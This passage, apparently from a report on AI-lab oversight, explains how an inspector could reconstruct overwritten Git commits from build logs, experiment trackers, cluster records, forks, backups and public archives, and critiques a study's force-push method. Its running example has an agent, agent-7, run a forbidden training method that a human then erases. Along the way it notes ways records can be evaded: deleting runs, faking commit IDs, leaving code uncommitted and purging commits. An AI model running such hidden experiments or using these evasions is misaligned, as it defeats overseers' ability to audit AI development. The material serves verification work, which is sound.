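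The inspector may then find part of the review in people's inboxes. When somebody comments on a pull request, GitHub sends notification emails that normally include the comment's text. Many teams also post these notifications to a chat channel. Deleting the pull request doesn't delete these copies. The lab usually also controls its email and chat systems, but they may have different administrators and longer retention periods than the code server. Somebody could fake an email in a single mailbox, so the evidence of Dana's objection to the training method would be more convincing if several colleagues had received the same message at 10:20.

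## Build logs, experiment trackers and package registries

Running code usually involves machines other than the one that hosts the repository. A build system downloads a commit, tests it and packages it. A scheduler assigns GPUs to an experiment, and an experiment tracker stores the results. Each of these systems has its own database. A force-push moves a branch on the Git server but changes nothing in those databases, so the old commit's ID stays there. Many teams test every push, so the rewrite may also cause the build system to log a run for the new commit.

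These systems also cover experiments that never had a pull request, since an agent still needs GPUs, and perhaps a build, to run one.

### One commit's path through a build

In the earlier example, agent-7 pushed commit B, which contained a new training method, on Monday at 14:30, and dana overwrote it on Tuesday at 08:05. Suppose that every push to this repository starts a build on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. By Monday evening, B could have left these records:

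| Record | What it contains | Who determines the link to B |
|---|---|---|
| Run entry | B's ID, branch, trigger event, account, time | The build service |
| Log | Everything the build's commands printed | Partly the service, partly the commands |
| Output file | The packaged program or a test report | The build script |
| Container image | The program and what it needs to run, often with B's ID as a label | The build script |
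| Provenance statement | B's ID, a hash of the image and a signature | The build service, if it does the signing |
| Registry entry | The image's hash, its name and the upload time | Nobody, unless the name includes B's ID |

The inspector should start with the run entries. The sample entry in GitHub's documentation includes the commit ID, the branch, the event that triggered the run (here a push), the file with the build instructions, the account and the time. Its title is "Update README.md"; for a push, the title is normally the first line of the commit message. Anyone who can read the repository can search its runs by commit ID, account, branch, event or date, and GitHub returns up to 1,000 results for each search. Because the inspector won't know in advance which commit IDs to search for, it makes more sense to list all the runs, a day at a time if there are more than 1,000, and check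 whether each run's commit is still in the repository's history.

An older version of GitHub's documentation shows that the run entry also includes the tree hash, which helps the inspector sort a long list of missing commits. If dana had only corrected B's message, the new commit would have the same tree hash as B, and the inspector could see that no file had changed, even if B were gone. In the example, no current commit has B's tree hash, so the inspector should ask about B first.

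The log can preserve pieces of the code. When a Python program crashes, the error message normally quotes the lines that were running. If a test of the new training method failed on Monday afternoon, the log may contain the method's name and a few of its lines.

A commit ID in a log can also be missing from the history for a harmless reason. When GitHub tests a pull request, it normally creates a temporary commit that merges the proposed branch with its target, then tests the result. The log shows the ID of that commit, which never joins a branch.

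Many builds produce a container image, which packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The build script can attach labels to the image, including a standard one for the commit ID. For AI research, the image itself may be more useful than its labels, because most of the code is in Python, which developers usually distribute as readable source files. An image built from B therefore probably contains the full training method, which would make it a content copy of B, although the lab may not think of it as one.

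A provenance statement describes how a file was built. The usual format comes from SLSA, an industry framework for securing software builds. The statement records the file's digest (a hash of its entire contents), the repository and commit it was built from, and the build system. A signature shows whether anyone has changed the statement since it was signed. If the build system signs the statement and keeps the key away from the build script, someone who controls the script can't forge a statement that links the file to a different commit.

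Finally, the build uploads the image to a registry, a server that stores packages for other machines to download. The registry lists the image under its digest and usually also under a readable name such as "trainer:latest". The name can move to a newer image, just as a branch moves to a newer commit, but the digest always identifies the same image. An inspector who finds a digest in a training job's settings can therefore use it to look up the provenance statement and read B's ID there, even if the build service has deleted its run entry.

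### How long build services keep their records

Until the end of September 2026, GitHub kept run entries for at least 400 days, whatever the customer's settings. Since October 1, it has kept them for the period the customer sets for logs and output files, which is 90 days by default, according to GitHub's *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026). Under the default setting, an inspector who arrived at a lab in early December 2026 would have found run entries going back to early September, rather than to autumn 2025 as under the old rule.

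The same change applies to test results that other companies' build services report to GitHub. Those services may still have their own records, which they keep for different periods:

| Service | Run entries and logs | Output files |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, private repository | 90 days by default, 400 at most | The same |
| GitHub, public repository | 90 days by default and at most | The same |
| GitLab's cloud service | Logs have no expiry date | 30 days unless the project sets another period |
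| CircleCI | 90 days, 180 days or 2 years, depending on the plan | 30 days by default |

GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts* gives the GitHub limits, and *Cloud Data Retention Policy and Settings* gives those for CircleCI, a company that specializes in builds. A lab that runs its own GitHub server can also keep logs and output files for 1 to 400 days, with a default of 90, according to GitHub's instructions for that product.

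A 400-day retention period is just long enough for yearly inspections, and an agreement could require the lab to choose it. Otherwise, the lab has an ordinary financial reason to prefer a shorter one, because GitHub charges for storing logs and output files. GitHub doesn't charge for storing run entries, but since October one setting has controlled how long all three are kept, so shortening it to save money also removes the run entries sooner.

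A change to GitHub's retention period applies only to new records, so a lab that hears of an inspection can't clear its existing logs by setting the period to one day. It would have to delete the runs themselves, which requires only write access to the repository, though each deletion should leave an entry in the audit log. On GitLab's cloud service, a lab can erase even a log with no expiry date, either on request or by deleting the whole pipeline (GitLab's term for a set of build steps) that it belongs to.

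### Experiment trackers

Researchers who train models often run the same script hundreds of times with small changes, and use an experiment tracker to record which version gave which result. The training script calls the tracker's library, which sends data to a server during the run. Weights & Biases (W&B) sells one of the best-known trackers. Its customers can send the data to W&B's cloud or to their own private server.

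Experiment trackers give an inspector the record closest to the research itself. They can link a commit to a training run, including its settings, results and hardware. How much they show about the code depends on what they capture automatically, and W&B's documentation is inconsistent about that.

Most of the W&B documentation agrees that the library records the commit ID by default. W&B's *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* says the library automatically collects the latest commit's ID and a link to the repository if the script runs inside a Git folder. W&B's *Save and diff code* says the commit ID is the only code information saved by default. The library's default settings leave Git capture on, and *Reproducing W&B Runs*, from the handbook of the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, also describes the capture as automatic. The exception is W&B's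 *Overview*, which lists the commit ID among the things that W&B logs only after the user turns on code saving.

It is less certain that W&B keeps uncommitted changes, the edits that a researcher or agent has made since the last commit. W&B can store these in a file called diff.patch. W&B's *Compare Code Across Runs* says that the tracker has always captured this file, while the *Overview* again says that it does so only when code saving is on. According to W&B's current instructions, code saving is off by default for all teams, and an organization's administrators can prevent any team from turning it on by default.

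| Data | Does W&B store it by default? |
|---|---|
| Commit ID and repository link | Yes, according to most of the documentation |
| Patch of uncommitted changes | Unclear |
| Source files | No, for teams |
| Text that the script prints | Yes |
| Processor, GPU and network use | Yes |

The inspector can settle the doubtful row by opening a few of the lab's runs and checking their files for a patch. The printed output is also worth reading, since training scripts often print their full settings when they start.

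A second kind of patch can reveal commits that were never pushed. It compares the local code with the version on the server, and its file name includes a commit ID. If an agent commits a training method, runs it and discards the commit without pushing, this patch could contain the whole change. By default, W&B doesn't create the patch when the local branch isn't linked to one on the server, and agents often work on temporary, unlinked branches. W&B treated this as a bug and fixed it in April 2026, but according to its release notes, users have to opt in.

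Other trackers have different defaults. Comet automatically logs the script's code, the Git details and a patch, according to a copy of its documentation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The older version of Neptune recorded the commit's ID, author, date and message, along with a patch and a "dirty" flag for uncommitted changes in the folder. Even without the patch, an inspector can tell from the flag, when set, that the commit alone isn't the code that ran.

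An inspector may find a commit ID in an experiment tracker but be unable to find the commit itself. A user described this problem in a question on W&B's forum, *How to Retrieve and Compare Code for Two WandB Experiments*. The user wanted to compare the code of two nearly identical experiments, one of which had crashed. W&B had logged a commit ID for each, but Git couldn't find one of the commits, even after the user downloaded every branch. The only code saved in W&B was a two-line file that imported the training function from elsewhere and called it. The user suspected that the missing commit had existed only on the machine that ran the job.

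An experiment tracker can list a run whose commit is missing from the repository, with no sign that anyone hid anything, and the commit's content may be permanently lost. A lab with thousands of agents would probably have many such runs. An inspector could at least ask for the machine's disk, if it still exists, or for the container image that the job used.

Users can also turn capture off. W&B's *How do I log metrics without saving code*, written for customers who want to keep proprietary code out of W&B, describes one setting that stops the library from reading the commit ID or the patch, and another that keeps patches only on the local machine. A frontier lab that uses an outside company's tracker has good commercial reasons to choose either setting, so its choice is weak evidence about its intentions.

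### Job records on computing clusters

An experiment tracker records a run only if the training script calls the tracker's library, and an agent can leave that call out. The scheduler, which shares a cluster's machines among its users, is harder to avoid. On a cluster where all GPU work goes through the scheduler, a job must register with it to get any GPUs.

Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, can keep an accounting database of past jobs. The database lists each job's account, name, machines and GPUs, when it was submitted, started and ended, and whether it succeeded. Slurm keeps these entries indefinitely unless administrators set a retention period. However, the database exists only if administrators have configured one, and they can edit it.

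The entry doesn't include a commit ID. If administrators turn on the option, Slurm also stores each job's batch script, the short file of commands that starts the job, which often names a folder, a commit or a container image. Without the script, the inspector can use the account, machine and time to match the job to a run in the experiment tracker. If agent-7 used 256 GPUs from Monday 16:00 to Tuesday 06:00 and no tracker run covers those hours, the inspector knows that a large job ran before dana's force-push and can ask what it was.

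Slurm's accounting works best when every experiment is its own job. If agents instead reserve a group of machines for a week and run one experiment after another on them, Slurm logs a single long job. The accounting then shows how much computing the agents had but little about how they used it.

### Registries and pinned hashes

Most programs use packages that other people wrote. A developer can request a package by version, such as 1.1, or pin it by also recording a hash of the exact code. If the code behind a pinned version later changes, anyone who builds the program gets an error. Developers normally pin packages to guard against attacks and accidents, but the hash is also an outside record of what the package used to be.

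Google runs a shared checksum database for public packages in the programming language Go. When someone first requests a particular version, the database computes a hash of its files and adds it to a log. By default, Go's tools check later downloads against that hash and refuse any that differ. The log's design lets outsiders detect a changed or deleted entry, even if Google made the change.

In 2025, developers deleted version 0.20.4 of Google's own go-containerregistry project and created it again with additional commits. Users' tools reported a checksum mismatch, and the project had to publish version 0.20.5 and declare 0.20.4 unusable as a Go package.

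Go's database can also preserve a commit ID. If a program uses a commit that has no version number, Go creates one from the commit's time and the first 12 characters of its ID. But the database covers only public code, and companies normally configure Go's tools not to look up internal packages there. The database could therefore help an inspector with software that a lab has published, but not with research code that never left the lab.

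Many other registries let people delete packages. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, authors can withdraw a new version within 72 hours if no other package depends on it, and later only under stricter conditions. Nobody can reuse the withdrawn version's number, so a different package can't take its place. A lab's private registry may have no such rules. Its administrators can delete the image built from B or move its name to another image, and the old digest will survive only where another system recorded it.

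A study of Git tags shows how rarely somebody downstream happens to hold the right hash. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) looked for moved or deleted tags in 328.4 million public repositories. They compared successive snapshots from the Software Heritage archive, as they had in their earlier work on altered histories. About 45.5 million of the repositories had tags, and the researchers found a total of 10.2 million alterations in 0.4 percent of those.

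About 94 percent of the tag alterations were deletions, many of them housekeeping. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, deleted tens of thousands of tags from one repository because they were slowing Git down. That repository and its forks account for over 740,000 deletions. The remaining 626,000 alterations were moves, and 68 percent of these changed the files that a user would get. Most of the rest changed only details of the commit, such as its message or date.

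Rapaport and colleagues then looked for downstream effects in Nixpkgs, a large collection of build recipes that pin source code by hash. They found 32 altered tags that recipes referred to by name. With Nixpkgs' cache of saved source code turned off, seven packages failed to build:

| Result | Packages | What the inspector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source unavailable because the tag was gone | 4 | A tag that once existed is missing |
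| Source didn't match the pinned hash | 3 | The files behind the tag have changed |
| No mismatch | 25 | Nothing |

A pinned hash exposed changed files in only three cases. For the other 25, the researchers think the recipe's author most likely recorded the hash after the tag had moved, which was too late for the pin to reveal the rewrite.

When a pin does predate the rewrite, the cache that kept these packages working stores the earlier source code. In the three mismatched cases, the inspector could compare the old files with the new ones. In the four cases where the tag had disappeared, the cache may be the easiest place to find the files.

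The same could happen inside a lab. Suppose an evaluation team's repository pins the training repository at commit B. When Dana overwrites B, the pin doesn't change, and the evaluation team's next build from a fresh download may fail. To remove the old pin, Dana would have to edit that repository too and rewrite its history, and do the same for every other project that depends on B. But probably no other project depends on an experiment that an agent ran for one night.

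### Moved tags and build logs in the tj-actions attack

Build records helped establish what happened in a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made GitHub build step that lists the files modified by a change. Thousands of projects included it in their build instructions, usually by tag. On March 14, an attacker moved the tool's tags to a malicious commit, and any project that then ran the tool under one of those tags ran the attacker's code.

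The commit copied the build machine's memory, including passwords and access tokens, into the build log. Anyone could read that log if the project was public.

Rapaport and colleagues used the archive's snapshots of a copy of the repository under the company Zendesk's account to reconstruct the change to the tags. They found that 346 tags had all moved to one commit, which no normal release process would do because the tags stood for different versions. The snapshots showed that 340 of the tags had stayed on their previous commits for at least 148 days. A maintainer can move tags back after an attack, and a fresh download of the repository then looks normal, so the earlier positions have to come from an outside record.

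Teams had to check their own build logs to find out whether they had run the malicious code, because the archive could show where the tags had pointed but not who had run the code. At the start of each run, GitHub's log lists every ready-made step with the tag the project requested and the full ID of the commit GitHub supplied. A team could search for the malicious commit's ID, then check the same log for leaked passwords and replace them. Investigators would need the Git server's records to find out who had moved the tags, since neither the archive nor the build logs could show this.

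An inspector could also use those lines at a lab whose teams share their own ready-made steps. If somebody has moved a tag from commit B to commit C, the logs of other teams' builds from Monday still list the tag with B's ID. GitHub keeps these logs for 90 days by default.

### Uncommitted code and false labels

An experiment tracker can log the correct commit ID even when that commit doesn't contain all the code that was run. Suppose agent-7 downloads commit A to a GPU machine, adds the new training method without committing it and starts a run. The tracker logs A's ID because A is the latest commit, but an inspector who reads A will find an ordinary training script. For this reason, the Kempner Institute tells researchers in its handbook to commit their changes before they start a run, but nothing forces an agent to do so.

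A patch of uncommitted changes would normally reveal the method, but an ordinary Git comparison leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git. If the agent put its method in such a file, the patch might show only the one line that loads it. In a notebook, where researchers run code in small pieces, W&B can save a history of every piece that ran and its output. That history doesn't depend on Git and would include the method if the agent had typed it in the notebook.

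The ID can also be false. W&B's *Class wandb.Settings* includes a setting for the commit ID to associate with a run, so whoever starts the run can supply A's ID while running B. This has legitimate uses, such as when the code runs from a container image that has no Git folder. A label on a container image is likewise text that the build script supplies. By contrast, GitHub supplies the ID in a run entry, so the agent that pushed the code can't choose a different one.

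A run entry shows only which commit the build started from. The build script may download more code from elsewhere while it runs, and if the lab owns the build machine, an administrator could swap files after it downloads the commit. A signed provenance statement has the same weakness, because the signature shows who made the statement but doesn't rule out tampering on the machine.

If a container image survives, the inspector can test the link by building the commit again and comparing the two digests. A match would be strong evidence, but many builds include the current time or fetch newer packages, so the digests often differ even when the commit is the right one. It is usually easier to open the image and compare its Python files with those in the commit that the label names. If the image contains all the repository's files unchanged, the inspector can also compute their tree hash and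 look for it in the run entries. In the example, the hash would match Monday's entry for B, even if the label on the image named A and the lab had deleted B from its server.

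## Forks, archives, backups and undeleted objects

Push records and build logs often contain only the ID of an overwritten commit. To find out what agent-7 put in commit B, an inspector needs a copy of its contents. The hosting server may never have deleted B, a colleague may have downloaded it on Monday evening, and a nightly backup may have captured it a few hours later. If the repository is public, an outside archive may also have a copy.

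### Overwritten commits on GitHub's servers

GitHub normally keeps unreachable data. Deleting it is risky because people may be pushing to the repository at the same time. Suppose the clean-up process has just picked an unreachable commit, B, for deletion when somebody creates a branch that points to it. Another developer then pushes new commits that build on B, and Git doesn't send B itself because the server already has it. If the clean-up then deletes B, the new commits are missing their parent and the repository is corrupt. GitHub wrote that such deletions had caused it problems, especially in busy repositories.

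Instead of deleting unreachable data, Git can move it to a separate file, a cruft pack, along with a list of when the server last wrote each item. If the time listed for B is Monday at 14:30, an inspector with access to the list can infer that the server had B by then. B may have arrived earlier, because Git updates the time when somebody sends the same data again. On a self-hosted server, an administrator could also edit the list.

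Even a server that deletes old data may keep B past the usual grace period, because Git won't delete an old unreachable commit while it is still keeping a newer unreachable commit that depends on it. If agent-7 had pushed another commit on top of B a month later, B would survive for as long as that commit did.

According to GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016), GitHub stores three copies of every repository on different servers and makes a new copy when a server goes offline. This protects against broken disks but not against a rewrite, because all three copies follow each push. B survives Dana's force-push only because GitHub doesn't remove the commits that the push leaves unreferenced.

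GitHub is now replacing this storage system. White and Dye (2026), in *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure*, report that GitHub has copied 99.99999 percent of its repositories to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Raman and Celenza (2026), in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, describe a design meant to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. According to Nesbitt's summary, background machines regularly merge the stored files into larger ones and check that the new files contain exactly the same objects before using them. This merging therefore shouldn't lose any overwritten commits.

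Nesbitt mentions no change to how long GitHub keeps unreachable data or how it stores forks. The new system is in a limited private preview, with a wider rollout planned for early 2027, so an inspector can expect the old practice for now. But GitHub has described that practice as its normal behavior, not as a promise. In GitHub's internal tests, 5,000 agents made 7,200 pushes a second to a single repository. If customers' agents start pushing at close to that rate, storing every overwritten commit forever will cost more, and GitHub might reconsider.

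While B is still on the server, anyone who can read the repository can open it by putting its ID into the address of a commit page. The page shows a notice that the commit doesn't belong to any branch. An inspector can therefore try every missing ID found in the push records, reviews and build logs before asking the lab for anything.

### Fork networks

GitHub stores a repository and its forks together as one network, and a commit pushed to one can often be opened through the others. In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon tested what happens when somebody deletes part of a network. Leon wrote it for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked passwords and keys.

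Leon forked a public repository, committed data to the fork and deleted the fork. The commit could still be opened through the original repository. When the original was deleted instead, GitHub made one of the forks the new root of the fork network, and the original's commits could still be opened through that fork, including some that the fork's owner had never downloaded. Leon also checked three often-forked public repositories of a large AI company and found 40 working access keys in deleted forks. People had apparently forked the code, pasted a key into an example file and then deleted the fork.

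If agent-7 forks the training repository, pushes a forbidden method to the fork and then deletes the fork, the commit containing the method may still be accessible through the training repository.

A lab can also expose internal commits by publishing a repository. Companies often develop a tool privately, make a private fork for features they want to keep to themselves, and later make the original public. Leon found that anyone who knew the commit IDs could then read commits made in the private fork before the original became public. GitHub separates the fork from the original at that point, so later commits to the fork stay private. An inspector who has commit IDs from a lab's internal build logs could try them on the lab's published repositories without the lab's help.

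People can sometimes find overwritten commits without knowing their IDs. GitHub accepts a shortened ID of as few as four characters if only one commit begins with them, and there are 65,536 combinations to try. In a large repository, many commits share their first four characters, so the search requires longer IDs and takes much more time.

Finding a commit this way is weak evidence of where it came from. Because forks share a network with the lab's repository, a commit page under that repository may show a commit that existed only in a fork. Anyone allowed to fork the repository could plant such a commit. The inspector needs a push record, or another record with the same commit ID, to show that the commit was once on the lab's own branch.

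Shared storage also makes it harder to purge a commit. According to GitHub's instructions for self-hosted servers, a single branch, tag, pull request or fork that still leads to the commit will stop the clean-up from deleting it. The administrator has to find and remove all of these, run the clean-up and then clear the cached pages. GitHub provides a command that lists every reference that still leads to a given commit, including those in forks. An inspector could ask the lab to run this command with B's ID.

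### Clones, mirrors and backups

Copies outside the server don't all contain the same things:

| Copy | What it contains | What happens to B after the force-push | Who can delete B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's clone | Branches and tags as of the last download | It stays until the developer downloads the new history, then usually for about another month | The developer, or whoever manages the computer |
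| Build machine's clone | Often only the latest commit | It disappears when the machine is wiped, often right after the build | The build system's administrators |
| Mirror | All branches and tags, and sometimes the hidden pull request references | The mirror's branch moves at the next update, and a later clean-up deletes B | The mirror's administrators |
| Backup made with Git | Branches and tags at the time of the backup | It stays until the backup expires, if it was on a branch that night | The backup administrators |
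| Backup of the server's disk | Everything on the disk, including unreachable data | It stays until the backup expires | The backup administrators |

A developer's clone can also show that the force-push happened. When a developer who had B downloads the new history, Git records the branch's old and new positions in the clone's reflog and marks the change as forced. The entry's time comes from the developer's computer, so it is independent of the server's clock.

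Dana can't delete B from other people's clones, and someone with a clone may put it back by accident. GitHub warns that if a developer with an old clone pulls the new history and then pushes, the removed commits can return to the server. It also warns that people with old clones will notice that the histories differ and can easily work out what was removed. A lab that wanted to get rid of B would have to ask every colleague who had it to delete or clean up their copy, and everyone it asked would learn that there was something to remove. It would have to do the same for any long-running agent with its own clone.

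A mirror is a second copy of the repository that updates automatically to match the first. Companies use mirrors to speed up downloads in other offices, or as a standby if the main server fails. A mirror also copies force-pushes, which makes it less useful to an inspector. It usually has no reflog either, so its clean-up can delete B after the two-week default for unreachable data. A mirror that updates once a day may still have B on its branch for some hours after Dana's push.

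Backups are more promising because they don't change after they are made. B was on the branch from 14:30 on Monday to 08:05 on Tuesday, so a backup at 02:00 on Tuesday would contain it, while a weekly backup on Sunday night would not. If Dana had replaced B by Monday evening, a backup made with Git would have missed it, but a copy of the server's disk would probably still include it as unreachable data.

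A series of backups can also help show when B arrived. If B is absent from Monday's backup and present in Tuesday's, it arrived between the two, provided nobody has altered them. To protect against ransomware, companies increasingly keep some backups in storage where nobody can change or delete a file before a set date. A lab that does this can't remove B from those backups before that date. Otherwise, backup administrators can delete any backup, and many companies routinely delete old ones after a few weeks or months.

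### Archives of public code

Three archives collect public code or records of it, and researchers have used them to find out how much overwritten history survives.

| Archive | What it collects | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Software Heritage | Complete snapshots of repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts | At intervals |
| World of Code | The contents of public repositories, which it never deletes | At intervals |
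| GH Archive | GitHub's stream of public events, including pushes | Continuously, apart from outages |

Software Heritage and World of Code hold copies of repository content. GH Archive records public GitHub events, mainly as IDs without content, but it can preserve the ID of a commit that existed for only a minute. GitHub cut its own retention of these events from 90 days to 30 in January 2025, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024), so older events survive only in outside archives.

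### Altered histories in Software Heritage

In their 2025 study of altered histories, Rapaport and colleagues started with more than 310 million repositories and packages in Software Heritage. The archive had visited only about a third of them at least twice, the minimum for a comparison, which left 111 million Git repositories. The team found altered histories in 1.22 million of these (1.10 percent).

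Pull request branches accounted for 37.57 percent of the alterations. Another 9.56 percent were on branches created by Renovate, a bot that proposes updates to a project's dependencies and rewrites its own proposals. But 11.39 percent were on main branches, where other people expect the history not to change. Development branches accounted for 0.88 percent.

The researchers also traced the alterations to 8.7 million root-cause commits, the ones somebody had changed directly, and sorted them by what had changed:

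| What changed | Share of root-cause commits |
|---|---|
| Files or folders | 76.8% |
| Only details such as the message, author or dates | 13.3% |
| Nothing, but the commit is now on a different branch | 9.9% |

An inspector could quickly set aside the second group by comparing tree hashes. The third group probably consists mostly of finished branches that somebody merged and deleted, which arguably isn't rewriting. In the first group, developers were about four times as likely to modify a file as to remove one. The files they changed most often were build settings, package lists and README files, which fits routine upkeep better than concealment.

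In about 75,000 repositories, the changes removed files whose names suggest passwords or private keys, and a check of a random sample confirmed that such files held private information. Software Heritage still had the files. In about 32,000 repositories, developers had altered the license file on the main branch, in some cases replacing one license with a completely different one so that the new one appeared to have always applied.

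Alterations were more common in popular repositories, rising from 0.3 percent of GitHub repositories with at most one star (a user's mark of approval) to over 3 percent of those with 100 or more. Popular projects may rewrite their histories more often, but the archive would also catch more of their rewrites if it visits them more often.

### Secrets in overwritten commits

Researchers can search GH Archive directly for overwritten commits. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched it for a common mistake in which developers accidentally push a password, then move the branch back to the previous commit and force-push, believing that this deletes the password.

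Such a push adds no commits, so Brizinov selected all push events since 2020 with an empty commit list. Each event also gives the branch's old tip, which here is the overwritten commit. Brizinov fetched each of these commits from GitHub and scanned its files for passwords and keys that still worked.

GitHub usually still had the commits. In one example, it served a commit ten years after the commit was overwritten in January 2015. The scan found thousands of working secrets. One was an access token for a developer's account with administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used program for managing network traffic between services. Istio's team revoked the token after Brizinov reported it. Companies paid Brizinov about $25,000 in rewards for such reports.

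The filter picks up only pushes that move a branch back without adding commits, although Brizinov describes the method as finding all deleted commits. Dana's push replaced B with a new commit, C, so the event would have listed C and the scan would have skipped that event. An inspector would have to follow C's parents to find B, as with the server's own push records.

The scan shows that a public commit can remain readable for years after it is overwritten if somebody has kept its ID. It doesn't show how often developers overwrite commits, because Brizinov was looking for secrets and didn't report what share of pushes were forced.

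### Force-pushes and missing events in World of Code

Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, tried to measure that by combining GH Archive with World of Code. Mockus took 1.118 billion commits listed in GH Archive's push events, looked for each one in World of Code and gave it one of three labels:

| Label | Share | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 53.35% | World of Code has the commit |
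| Rewritten | 6.47% | World of Code lacks it, and a force-push appears to have overwritten it |
| Never collected | 40.18% | World of Code lacks it, with no sign of a force-push |

Mockus reports at least one force-push in 25.47 percent of 78 million repositories, which is 23 times the share in which Rapaport and colleagues found an altered history.

Some of the difference is to be expected, because Software Heritage captures a repository only when it visits. B was on its branch for about 17 and a half hours, so an archive that visited once every 30 days, at a random time, would have had about a 2 percent chance of capturing it. Several rewrites between two visits also appear as one. Rapaport and colleagues note that a better count would need almost continuous archiving.

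The studies also count different things. Rapaport and colleagues needed to see a commit disappear between two snapshots, and they included hosts other than GitHub. Mockus used GitHub's record of pushes and didn't need a copy of the commit. Even so, most of the 25.47 percent may be unrelated to force-pushes.

GitHub's public push events have no field that marks a push as forced, so Mockus inferred force-pushes from the order of events. The method sorts a branch's events by time and compares each event's old tip with the previous event's new tip. If they differ, it counts a force-push. In the server's push log, the same mismatch is a sign that an entry is missing.

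Mockus gives an example of three push events on a branch, from nothing to A, from A to B, and from A to C. The last event lists A as the old tip although the branch was already at B, and Mockus concludes that this push overwrote B. But GitHub's documentation defines the old tip as the most recent commit on the branch before the push. If somebody force-pushes C over B, the event should therefore list B as the old tip, which matches where the previous push left the branch.

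The definition hasn't changed recently. It also appears in GitHub's *Event types*, an older version of the same documentation, and in docs.rs' *openapi-github 0.1.0*, a copy of GitHub's technical description of its webhooks. In a scan that serves as a practical test of the definition, Brizinov looked up the old tips of pushes that had moved a branch back and found commits that were no longer on any branch. Under Mockus's reading, each old tip would have been a commit that was still on a branch.

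With GitHub's definition, the method gives the wrong answer in two common cases:

| What happened | Events in the archive | Does Mockus count a force-push? | Did anyone overwrite B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana force-pushes C over B, and the archive records everything | A to B, B to C | No | Yes |
| Colleagues add D and then E on top of B, and the archive misses the push of D | A to B, D to E | Yes | No |
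| Somebody moves the branch back to A and then adds C, and the archive misses the move back | A to B, A to C | Yes | Yes |

The last row matches Mockus's example, where the conclusion is right but the push that overwrote B is missing from the archive. The method misses every force-push that the archive recorded properly, and it counts a lost record of an ordinary push as a rewrite. The 25.47 percent is therefore the share of repositories with a mismatch in their recorded events, which could be higher or lower than the share with a force-push.

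Mockus did consider missing events, but only 440,594 of the 166.7 million mismatches fall across a known GH Archive outage. Force-pushes could explain the rest, but so could single events that the archive lost without a full outage. GitHub's events for creating and deleting a branch don't include a commit ID, so if somebody deletes a branch and recreates it under the same name, the next push may cause a mismatch. Two pushes in the same second could also end up in the wrong order. The total is surprisingly large for any of these causes, and nobody has shown which accounts for most of it.

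Mockus also argues that a missing event would rarely put a commit in the "rewritten" group, because World of Code would almost always have an ordinary commit. The study's results contradict this, since World of Code lacked 46.65 percent of all the commits Mockus looked up.

About 10 million repositories have at least one commit labeled as rewritten, but for some 8.7 million of them World of Code has none of the commits in the push events, which is another sign that the label is unreliable. Mockus concludes that these projects force-pushed away everything they had ever published. It seems more likely that World of Code never collected those repositories, perhaps because their owners deleted them or made them private before it could. A force-push leaves the branch at a new tip, and World of Code doesn't have that commit either.

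The comparison with World of Code doesn't depend on the mismatches, so the totals of 53.35 percent of commits found and 46.65 percent missing are still valid. The division of the missing commits into rewritten and never collected isn't reliable, so neither is Mockus's estimate, based on that division, that rewriting hides 10.82 percent of developers' output. Mockus gives several innocent reasons for the missing commits, such as World of Code not having revisited a repository since the push. An inspector can still learn from the total that, even for public code, an archive that tries to collect everything had only about half of the commits whose IDs another archive had recorded.

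A researcher could also use the push events to get a better count by checking whether each new tip descends from the old one, wherever World of Code or GitHub still has the commits. Until somebody does this, Rapaport and colleagues' 1.10 percent is the more trustworthy figure. It is probably too low because their method misses short-lived commits, although it also counts some deleted branches that nobody rewrote.

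### Missing commit lists since October 2025

GH Archive records less about pushes made since October 7, 2025. Before then, each public push event included the number of commits in the push and details of up to 20 of them. GitHub removed both, explaining that producing them required slow requests to other systems and that events could take up to eight hours to appear (GitHub, 2025). A push event now contains the repository, an ID for the push, the branch, and the branch's tips before and after the push. Like every event, it also includes the account and time.

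An inspector can find Dana's force-push from the tips alone, but if she overwrites several commits that agent-7 pushed together, the tips identify only the last one. If the inspector can get a copy of that last commit, its parents lead to the earlier ones. Otherwise, the earlier commits' IDs are lost, and the inspector can't match them to build logs or experiment trackers.

Brizinov's filter, which looks for pushes with an empty commit list, also fails on newer events because they no longer include that list. Somebody repeating the scan would have to look up and compare the branch tips before and after each push, which takes far more requests to GitHub.

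GitHub said that the change lost no data because users could still request the details separately. They can do so only while GitHub has the commits and they can still read the repository. Ordinary users also lost data until they adapted. Harness, a company whose product measures developers' work, had to go back and collect commits missing from October 2025 to early January 2026, according to its help page *Commit ingestion*.

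### Private repositories

None of the three archives covers private repositories, and a frontier lab's training code is almost certainly private. If a lab publishes a repository after rewriting its history, the archives receive only the new version, although a private fork like the ones Leon tested may expose some of the earlier commits.

GitHub stores private and public repositories the same way. If the lab uses the cloud service, an overwritten commit will normally stay on GitHub's servers, and an inspector with read access can open it by its ID. If the lab runs its own GitHub server, the commit may still be there, but the lab's administrator can purge it. A lab that builds its own source control system decides what to keep. Clones and backups work the same way for private code as for public code, though everyone who holds them probably works for the lab.

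The lab's private push records can be more detailed than the public ones. GitHub removed the commit lists from its events but kept them in its webhook messages. Those messages also mark forced pushes, so with them Mockus would not have had to guess which pushes were forced.

Somebody has to archive private code deliberately. Periodic snapshots would have the same problem as Software Heritage's, since an inspector who copied the repository every three months would almost certainly miss B. A program could instead download each new tip as soon as the webhook message for a push arrives. It would have downloaded B within seconds on Monday afternoon, long before Dana replaced it. This copy would contain all of the lab's code, including its most valuable secrets, so the lab would probably insist on storing it on its own premises. The inspector would then need a way to check that nobody had removed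 anything from it.

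## Which records AI labs hold and which outsiders hold

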